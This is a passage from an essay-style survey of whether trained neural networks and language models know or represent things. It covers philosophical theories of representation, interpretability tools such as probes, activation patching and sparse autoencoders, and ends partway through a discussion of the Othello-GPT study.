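# Do trained neural networks know things? Representation, stored knowledge and knowing how

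## What does the question ask, and what is a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. A language model is a neural network whose basic task is to predict how a text continues, by computing the probability of each possible continuation. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a current language model will output "Paris", and both engineers and ordinary users tend to say that the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

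Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by "know". On a traditional account, a person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has a true belief that it is there and some justification for that belief. She also has the concepts the belief involves, including at least a rough idea of what a tower and a city are. People who say that a language model "knows" something could mean this or any of several weaker things.

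On the weakest reading, the model completes the sentence correctly, so its behaviour conforms to the fact. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains why conformity is weak evidence of how a network works. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat. It may conform just as well to the rule that slit pupils mean cat, and its answers on those pictures don't show which rule, if either, describes how it works. On a stronger reading, some structure inside the network causes it to answer "Paris" whether the prompt mentions the tower's location, the way to reach it or the city a visitor should book, and altering that structure would alter all these answers together. A still stronger reading is that the structure represents the tower's location, as a map does, and could therefore misrepresent it. Saying that the network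 believes the tower is in Paris claims even more, since a belief normally affects much else that the believer says and does. Knowledge in the philosopher's sense requires all this and a reason why the belief's truth is more than luck. "It knows" can also mean that the model has an ability, such as answering questions about geography, or suggest that the model can tell which questions it is able to answer.

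Knowing that something is the case seems to differ from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* contrasts knowing that Ithaca is in New York State with knowing how to play the piano. A good pianist may be unable to say what her fingers do, and someone who has memorised a piano manual may still be unable to play a scale. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that, and philosophers still disagree about this. The difference is harder to see from a language model's output, because the model both states facts and writes skilful programs by predicting text.

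A representation's vehicle is also distinct from its content. In an example from the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the lines on a map are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Spilling coffee on the map damages the vehicle but not the territory. In a network, the vehicle might be a pattern of numbers across thousands of units, and the content might be that the tower is in Paris. Engineers' vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes names a component inside a model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. What a model represents and which part of it does the representing are separate research questions. The word "representation" is also used loosely. Machine-learning papers often apply it to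 any intermediate pattern of activity, whereas philosophers want the pattern to have the job of carrying information, and their theories differ over what gives it that job.

Beliefs, too, invite two descriptions. Take someone who has known her mother's birthday for forty years and is now asleep. One can describe her belief as stored: some lasting inner state holds the date, and she calls on it when she needs it. One can also describe it as dispositional: she is ready to give the date when asked, to buy a present in time and to correct a calendar that has it wrong, and her believing consists in that readiness. In her case the two descriptions probably go together. They can come apart, though. Most people have never considered whether there is a piano on the Moon, and they are ready to deny it at once, with no stored sentence to that effect. (Philosophers also use "dispositional" more loosely,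 for any belief not currently in mind, and in that usage a stored belief is dispositional too.)

### One prompt through a language model

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. Suppose a transformer receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A program first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then gets a vector, called its embedding, which is a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. Training tends to give words with similar meanings similar embeddings. At this stage, the vector for "Tower" is the same whether the preceding word is "Eiffel" or "water".

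The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, eighty of them in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, usually called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both layers add their results to what is already there. Writing $x$ for the vector at one position, and leaving out some rescaling, a block computes

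$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position $j$, a head computes a key $k_j$, which works like an index entry, and a value $v_j$, which holds the information to pass on. At the current position $i$, it also computes a query $q_i$. The better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the larger the share $a_{ij}$ of $v_j$ in the head's output, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. If training has shaped a head so that its query at "in" matches its key at "Tower", the vector at "in" receives information about the tower.

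Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the division of labour with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries the information that the first name is "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers there combine the two names and use their weights to add associated information, including that he plays basketball. Another attention head carries this information to the last position. The network presumably processes the Eiffel Tower prompt in much the same way, with "Paris" in place of "basketball". After the last block, a final set of weights turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

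Everyday talk about what a network "contains" doesn't distinguish its weights from its activations. The weights determine how the network computes every key, query and MLP output, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are vectors that the network computes afresh for each text. If the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is even when no one is using it, the weights alone must make that true. But if a user mentions that her dog's name is Biscuit and the model uses the name ten lines later, no weight has changed. The name reached the later line through keys and values that the network computed at the earlier one. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, a prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 of these links (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. An ordinary speaker would say that the model knows both the tower's location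 and the dog's name, though the model keeps only the tower's location after the conversation ends.

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$ of the token that came next, across a body of text that may run to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues texts plausibly but is unreliable at following instructions. A plausible continuation can also be false. If the text so far is a story in which thieves have carried the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the better prediction for the tower's location is "Berlin". In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues, and then on human rankings of its responses, which favour helpful and honest answers.

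Some critics focus on the first stage of training and argue that a language model only predicts words, so it cannot know anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. Critics who argue this way overlook post-training and mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Rejecting this bad argument against knowledge does not give us a reason to think that language models know things.

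### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

To find out what a trained network does, researchers look at its activations, and the simplest tool for this is a probe. To test whether the activations carry the information that a landmark is in France, a researcher runs many sentences about landmarks through the model, records the vector $h$ at some layer each time, and fits a classifier such as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Only $w$ and $b$ change during the fitting. If the probe then does well on landmarks left out of the fitting, the information can be decoded from the activations.

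A network does not necessarily use the information its activations contain. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a clear example in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

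A high score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a sufficiently flexible probe recovers any property that is computable from the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomised labels and distrusting it if it learns those nearly as well. If a linear probe fails, that shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists caveats by Belinkov, including that researchers must choose in advance which property to look for.

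To test for use, researchers intervene. They may erase some information from the activations and see whether performance suffers, or they may swap activations between two runs, a technique called activation patching. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The researcher runs both and records the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one vector, at one layer and position, replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. The effect, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines it, is the difference that the transplant makes to some chosen score. With the probability of "Paris" as the score, that is

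$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{unpatched}}(\text{Paris}),$$

where both terms come from runs on the Colosseum prompt. A large rise means that the transplanted vector carries something that matters to the answer. Every layer and position needs its own run, which makes a thorough search of a large model expensive.

Patching gives better evidence of use than probing does, but a changed output doesn't always show how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range that the network produces on its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses the hazard that a patch can also succeed by activating a dormant pathway, one that contributes nothing in ordinary operation. The output then changes as the hypothesis predicted,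 even though the hypothesis is wrong about how the network normally gets its answer.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that of finding the vehicles in the first place. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It rebuilds each activation vector $x$ as a sum $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$ of learned directions $d_j$, and its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once:

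$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". Unlike probing, this method does not require them to choose a property beforehand.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the directions the network itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In their more realistic setting, four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose key parts they froze at random values or kept close to their random starting values. The restricted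 versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the ordinary ones. The artificial test assumes that superposition is true and that features point in random directions, so its recovery rates may not carry over to real models. The comparison on real models is harder to dismiss. A readable label on a direction is a hypothesis about the network that needs support from an intervention. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports explanation and control.

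### Candidates for the knower

These tools examine a model's weights and activations, and the weights store the tower's location between conversations. Both facts are reasons to attribute any knowledge the tools uncover to the model. But the model is an awkward subject of beliefs because it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs seems to fit it. Beckmann and Butlin attribute these objections to David Chalmers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and he says this entity has "quasi-beliefs".

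The assistant character is another candidate for the knower. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining produces a model able to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs to the character, as we do with people in a story, but riskier to ascribe them to the model. They mention a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. The weights presumably still held the modern figure. If so, someone who treats the weights as the knower can say that the model knew the right number but gave the wrong one, while someone who treats the character as the knower would say it had a false belief.

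Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting character that could have beliefs. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process one step of the same conversation, and he holds that only the transcript connects the steps. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more from one token to the next than the transcript records. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so a change of hardware does not matter. They argue that nobody could efficiently predict such a conversation without ascribing mental states to the character. Their case depends on the view, which they do not try to prove, that this kind of predictive success is enough for having a mind.

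Finally, there is the whole system that people use, which combines a model with a search engine, databases and notes from earlier sessions. Such a system can look up when the Eiffel Tower closes tonight, even though the model's weights may well lack that information. If a developer replaces the model but keeps the notes, the system can still tell a user her dog's name, which she mentioned to the old model, even though none of the old weights remain.

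## What makes an inner state a representation?

Suppose researchers give a language model thousands of prompts about landmarks, half of them in Europe. They find a unit that is on for 95% of the European landmarks and off for 95% of the others. When they hold the unit at zero, none of the model's outputs change. Does the unit represent a landmark as being in Europe? Its activity closely matches whether the landmark is in Europe, but the model doesn't seem to use that activity. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matters more, and about what else a representation needs.

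### Carrying information

Information theory can measure how closely the unit fits the property. The entropy of a variable, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the average surprise, in bits, of learning its value. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the mutual information of two variables as the amount by which one reduces the entropy of the other:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

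Let $Z$ be whether the landmark is in Europe and $U$ whether the unit is on. Half the landmarks are European, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Someone who knows the unit's state still has a 5% chance of being wrong about the landmark, which leaves

$$H(Z \mid U) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

The unit therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information about the property. A unit that was on or off at random would carry none.

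Mutual information is too common to amount to representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without involving any mind or purpose. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Yetman notes, so the landmark's location carries 0.71 bits about the unit, but nobody thinks that a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower represents part of a language model.

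Fred Dretske, who tried to build a theory of mind out of information, used a stricter notion. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the signal makes it certain, given what the receiver already knows. Our unit makes it only 95% probable that a landmark is in Europe, so by this standard it does not carry that information. Dretske gives the example of a bag that holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who draws a red ball without looking doesn't know that it is red, and he sees no reason to say that she has that information. He also wants information to be preserved when it is passed on, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. No threshold below certainty guarantees this. If each unit in a chain copied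 the one before it with an independent 5% chance of error, a second unit would match the landmark's location 90.5% of the time and a tenth only 67%. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that requiring certainty was a mistake, but not one that defeats Dretske's wider project.

Dretske holds that false information is not information, so a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. He therefore needs a separate explanation of how a mind can get things wrong. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is obviously possible on a looser theory, where positive correlation is enough for content. On such a theory, our unit represents landmarks as European and is wrong one time in twenty.

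But what makes those cases errors? Suppose the unit also comes on for the half-size copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. This is a mistake if the unit means "in Europe", but not if it means "in Europe or a copy of something in Europe", and the unit correlates even better with that second property. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *Covariance II*, from Robert Cummins's book on mental representation, describes the problem for what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. Things other than cats sometimes cause people to think "cat", and it is hard to see how the theory could count those thoughts as mistakes instead of adding their causes to the meaning.

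Dretske's first answer was that learning fixes the content. While a child is learning to recognise ducks, an inner structure acquires the role of carrying the information that something is a duck, and it keeps that content when a decoy later triggers it. Critics reply that a decoy would also have triggered it during the lessons, had one been present, so we could equally say that the child learned to detect ducks or decoys. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that the appeal to learning does not show how error is possible. The same difficulty arises for our unit if the training text never mentioned the tower in Las Vegas.

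### Having a function

A faulty doorbell may ring when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ringing to mean that someone has, because that is what doorbells are for. Feser (2010) uses this example to explain how Dretske came to rely on functions. Something whose function is to indicate a condition can fail to indicate it correctly. A doorbell gets its function from people, so Dretske looked for functions in nature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the low-oxygen water they need to survive. A bar magnet can draw them up into water that kills them. If their magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is, the bar magnet has made them misrepresent it.

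Theories of this kind, called teleosemantic theories, differ over which part of a system has the function that determines what a representation means. For Ruth Millikan it is the consumer, the part that responds to the representation. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present. For Karen Neander it is the producer. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe her view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving because the state has the function of responding to such things. If an experimenter drags a small dark pellet past the toad, the toad sees it correctly on Neander's view, but makes a mistake if the content depends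 on what its feeding needs. The toad's evolutionary history seems compatible with both descriptions, and this indeterminacy is a standing difficulty for teleosemantics.

Nicholas Shea's version extends more easily to machines. As Harding (2023) summarises it in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Our unit does not count as a representation on this view or on Millikan's, since no later part of the model depends on it and it explains none of the model's successes. A theorist who looks only at history might hesitate, because the unit could be vestigial, having guided the model's answers until further training shifted that role to other parts.

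Theories that make content depend on history have an odd consequence for Swampman, philosophers' example of a creature that comes into existence by chance as an exact physical copy of a living person. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, these theories imply that Swampman's inner states have no content, because he has neither ancestors nor a learning history. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to output the weights of a trained language model, the two networks would answer every question alike, but on these theories only the trained one could represent anything. People who find this absurd have a reason to prefer theories that base content on how a system works now.

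### Whether training confers functions

In gradient descent, the usual method of training, an algorithm changes each weight $w$ by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss $L$, a measure of the network's error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this gives weights functions much as natural selection gives functions to organs. Weights that reduce error tend to survive training, just as traits that help an organism tend to spread. They acknowledge that mutations are random and gradient steps are not, but they don't think this matters, because both processes supply a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

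Conditioning is perhaps a better comparison than evolution. According to Stich, Dretske later held that an animal's inner state acquires the function of indicating a condition when conditioning links the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition. Similarly, if our unit's activity had helped the model answer questions about Europe, gradient descent could have strengthened the unit's connection to those answers for that reason. Gradient descent also adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error, whereas natural selection acts on whole organisms.

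However, some parts of a network may remain after training even though they never helped it. As long as nothing downstream responds to the unit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights that feed it is zero, so errors about Europe cannot shape those weights. The unit's 95% match could then be a by-product of the weights' random starting values and of what other units pass on. A useless organ usually takes some of an animal's resources to maintain, but a useless unit may not increase the loss unless training also penalises large weights. We therefore can't infer from a network's success that each of its components has a function.

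It is also debatable which function training confers. The loss in pretraining depends only on how well the model predicts text, so a critic could say that every component's only function is to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world may be a means to good prediction, though this leaves open whether the resulting content is about the world. Harding points out that pretraining and later tuning use different objectives. For example, a state that leads the model to continue a story with the tower in Berlin might count as a success in pretraining but a failure when the model is answering a user's question. Harding also notes that it is unclear whether what a model picks up from its prompt counts as learning in Shea's sense.

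These functions need not be only the developers' purposes, in the way that a doorbell's function is its owner's. Breeders chose which sheepdogs would have puppies, but a sheepdog's perception of sheep does not belong to the breeder. Philosophers who trace all natural functions back to evolution can raise a more serious objection. They can say that a person's learned states get their functions from a learning mechanism that evolved to produce useful states. A network's learning algorithm was designed instead, so these philosophers could allow at most that it passes on a function its designers gave it. On theories like Shea's, in which learning itself can confer functions, there is a good case that gradient descent gives a component a function, provided that the component contributed to what training reinforced.

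### Mirroring structure

A map represents a region partly by having a similar structure. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, spells out a liberal version of this similarity. There must be a one-to-one mapping $f$ from parts of the vehicle to parts of the target, and it must preserve at least one relation. That is, for some relation $R$ in the vehicle and some relation $R^*$ in the target,

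$$\text{if } v_a \, R \, v_b, \ \text{then } f(v_a) \, R^* \, f(v_b).$$

On an ordinary map, if one dot is above another, the first city is north of the second. The relation between the symbols can also differ in kind from the relation it mirrors. On a slide rule, adding lengths corresponds to multiplying numbers, since $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$. Charles Gallistel and Adam King, who study memory in animals, require that a representational system have this sort of correspondence and use it by operating on its symbols. They contrast such a system with a look-up table, which can "only give back what has been already put in" (quoted by Yetman). For example, a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

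Structural theories allow for error in an intuitive way, since a map that shows Rome north of Paris gets the relation wrong. But the same map would accurately depict some other possible arrangement of cities. If similarity alone determined what the map was about, we would have no reason to call it a bad map of Europe. Cummins therefore distinguishes a representation's content from its target, the thing the system is using it to represent, and treats error as a mismatch between the two. Something besides similarity, such as the map's use or function, then has to determine the target.

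Structural similarity is also easy to find. If any relation counts, however contrived, a set of parts can mirror any other set of the same size. Shea responds by counting only similarities that the system can exploit. Paweł Gładziejewski's widely used definition, which Facchin adopts, requires that the similarity guide the system's actions, that it be able to do so when the target is absent, and that the system be able to detect the resulting errors. Our unit's two states, on and off, clearly share only one relation with "in Europe" and "not in Europe", which is being different, and that similarity guides nothing. A layer would be a much more serious candidate if the distances between its vectors for landmarks matched distances on the globe and later layers used those vector distances. Facchin argues that neuroscientists have not observed brain structures that meet all these conditions either.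 If he is right, failing to meet them would not distinguish networks from people.

### Playing the right causal role

For Fodor, a mental representation must do more than correlate with something in the world. It must also have causal powers, and its effects must follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning. For example, someone who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. Similarly, a network's state for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" should combine with its state for "Paris is in France" to yield the answer that the tower is in France. Our unit has no effect on any answer, so it does not meet Fodor's requirement.

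Fodor added a theory of asymmetric dependence to explain what a representation is about and how it can be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule makes people think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing the thought, painted mules would stop causing it too, but zebras would still cause it if painted mules did not. So the thought is about zebras, and the mule causes a mistake. Similarly, if the unit responded to the tower in Las Vegas only because it responded to European landmarks, its response to the tower would count as an error. Critics ask why the dependence runs in only one direction. If the answer is that the thought already means "zebra", Fodor has assumed what he set out to explain. Slater finds both Fodor's and Dretske's proposals inadequate.

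### More than a relay

Suppose instead that deleting the unit left the model unable to answer whether a landmark was in Europe. The unit would then carry information and affect the output, but William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that this still would not make it a representation. When someone fires a gun, the trigger moves the firing pin, which causes the shot. The pin's position carries information about the trigger, but its role in this causal chain already explains everything that calling it a representation would. Ramsey says that a posited representation must meet a "job description" by doing something, as a representation, that a mere cause or relay would not. In a passage that Yetman quotes, he complains that the representational theory of mind is turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

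A map meets Ramsey's demand because a traveller uses it as a stand-in for the terrain. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, claims that many states of artificial networks meet it too. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible shades each, and no system could memorise a response to every possible image of that size. So to behave intelligently, Poldrack argues, a system must have inner states that reflect the structure of the world. This is a good reason to expect such states somewhere in a successful network, but it gives less support to the claim that any particular state is one of them, since the network could also contain many relays.

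Yetman tries to draw the line by looking at the range of behaviour that a state supports. On his account, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. It carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
4. The state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, so it explains much more than one successful trip. By the same reasoning, a unit that only switched on the word "Europe" would look like a relay, while a state that also helped the model name local currencies, work out time zones and plan train journeys would be more like a map. Yetman offers his conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and leaves open whether they are necessary.

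### Harding's test for language models

Harding proposes three criteria that researchers can check by experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property in a given task if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She intends these criteria as building blocks for different philosophical theories, not as a new theory.

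The information criterion requires a probe that works on new inputs. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once the activations are known, so subtracting the error from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe that read our unit and gave 95% confidence each time would have an error of about 0.29 bits, which again gives 0.71 bits, so the unit meets the criterion.

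Harding's test for use is a stricter erasure experiment. Removing information about one property must leave information about other properties roughly unchanged and make performance worse in the expected way. She discusses a model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. Suppose it first gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something else.

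Deleting one unit doesn't meet this test. Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information however the rest of the network might plausibly read it. If other units in the layer also indicate whether the landmark is in Europe, a probe of the whole layer would still succeed after the deletion, and the model might too. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need this unit. To find out whether the layer as a whole represents the property, someone would have to remove the information from all of it.

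A matching test for misrepresentation is to correct the information and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the relevant activations towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the explanation. The same sort of correction to our unit would be to switch it off for the tower in Las Vegas, which would presumably change nothing. On Harding's test, the unit's mismatches would therefore not count as misrepresentations.

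*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a clear case that meets all three criteria. A network receives two pairs of items and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. When the items are pictures of faces, one inner variable tracks whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression, and the network compares it with another variable for the first pair. If the second pair's variable registers two different expressions as the same, the final answer is wrong, and the misrepresentation helps explain why.

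Yetman thinks Harding should drop the third criterion, which requires that error be possible. Someone who consistently reads a good map upside down will get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. These examples show that a wrong answer is an unreliable sign of misrepresentation, but the highway map is still wrong about the side streets. It seems better to keep the criterion without assuming that error always harms performance, an assumption Harding does not make.

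### Representation as a tool of explanation

Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about what a state represents beyond what it helps us to explain. Frances Egan holds that a computational theory of vision or memory explains how a system works by specifying the mathematical function it computes. When we say that the system represents edges or faces, we add a gloss that connects the computation to the ability we wanted to explain. On this view, only the vehicles have causal effects, and we might gloss the same computation differently in different surroundings. Misrepresentation is then error relative to the task we chose to explain.

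Rosa Cao defends a related position, which she calls representational pragmatism. She counts a state as a representation if researchers can pick it out reliably and manipulate it to produce the effects a representation should have. Yetman quotes her as requiring that changing the representation alter behaviour in ways that make sense given its supposed content. Our unit is easy to pick out, but it fails this requirement. Egan would presumably see no reason to call it a representation of Europe either, since doing so would not help explain anything the model does.

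In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond sets aside the search for a definition and asks what scientists gain by talking about representations. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, researchers understand the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, by describing what they do in terms of the motions of the sun and moon. This description is equally useful whether or not the gears "really" represent the moon.

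Critics usually object that such views make representation depend on our interests, even though a network would give the same answers if nobody studied it. Cao's requirement partly answers this objection, because researchers cannot choose what happens when they change a state. Egan and Richmond also apply their views to brains, so they give no reason to treat networks as a special case. But they are writing about inner states that scientists posit, such as edge detectors and neural maps. Someone could agree with them about all of these and still think that a person's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is amounts to more than a useful way for others to describe her.

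## Do trained networks contain representations that they use?

A neural network might turn inputs into outputs in at least two ways. It might build representations, which are inner states that stand for features of the input or of the world, and compute its output from them. Or it might only look up its output in a huge list, stored during training, of inputs paired with suitable outputs, with some randomness in the choice. Yetman argues that language models sometimes look up outputs in this way, but that representations drive at least part of their behaviour.

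The look-up hypothesis is hard to dismiss on general grounds, because a table can reproduce any finite set of answers that a system with representations would give, and models with billions or trillions of weights have room for a very long table. Yetman finds versions of the hypothesis in several well-known criticisms of language models. For example, the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) describes a language model as stitching together sequences from its training text according to how they tend to combine. Yetman points out that this might describe only the model's task of continuing text in a likely way. It conflicts with his view only if it also describes how the model performs that task. Freire, Nahon and colleagues say in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that people misread the parrot metaphor when they take it to deny that these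 models have any learned internal structure.

Yetman's argument against look-up is that a table has no answer for a question that isn't in it, so researchers can test a model on inputs it has never met. In one study he discusses, Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. Since the model could have memorised such pairs during training, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the distances and directions between colours. The model scored 36%. When they shuffled the codes at random instead, it scored 13%. It therefore seems to have used the relations among the colours,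 although it was still wrong about two times in three. (The scoring was strict, and "wine" counted as a mistake for "dark red".)

Defenders of look-up can reply that the table is approximate. For example, a translation program might sort English words by the pairs of letters they contain. "Kitty" shares three pairs with "kitten", so the program gives the French for "kitten", even though "kitty" is not on its list. Yetman answers that the program's categories are themselves learned representations of features of the input. He may be claiming too much, since a category that only ever selects one French word looks more like one of Ramsey's relays than like a map. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Yetman similarly replies that compression may be how a network comes to have representations.

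A network might also use neither a table nor a map. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from a school she has never driven to from there. She might use a map, try every road in turn, or follow a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. We can't tell which she did just from knowing that she arrived with the children. Language models take such shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT tended to judge that one sentence implies a second when the second uses only words from the first. By that rule, "the doctor saw the lawyer" implies "the lawyer saw the doctor". The rule works well on many standard tests but fails on tests designed to expose it.

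This possibility weakens Yetman's argument by elimination, because evidence against a look-up table could be evidence for a shortcut. He accepts that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, and proposes looking inside the network with probes and interventions.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc placed on the third move may have changed colour several times by the thirtieth, and its current colour affects which later moves are legal.

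Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on nothing but lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, such as "C4", and the network was given no information about the board, not even that C4 is next to C5. The researchers trained one version on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games they had not seen, the championship version's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-game version's 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

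To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the missing games do pass through familiar positions, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only the moves, so it would first have to identify those positions as the same.

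Li and colleagues then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at best. Probes with a hidden layer got it down to 1.7%.

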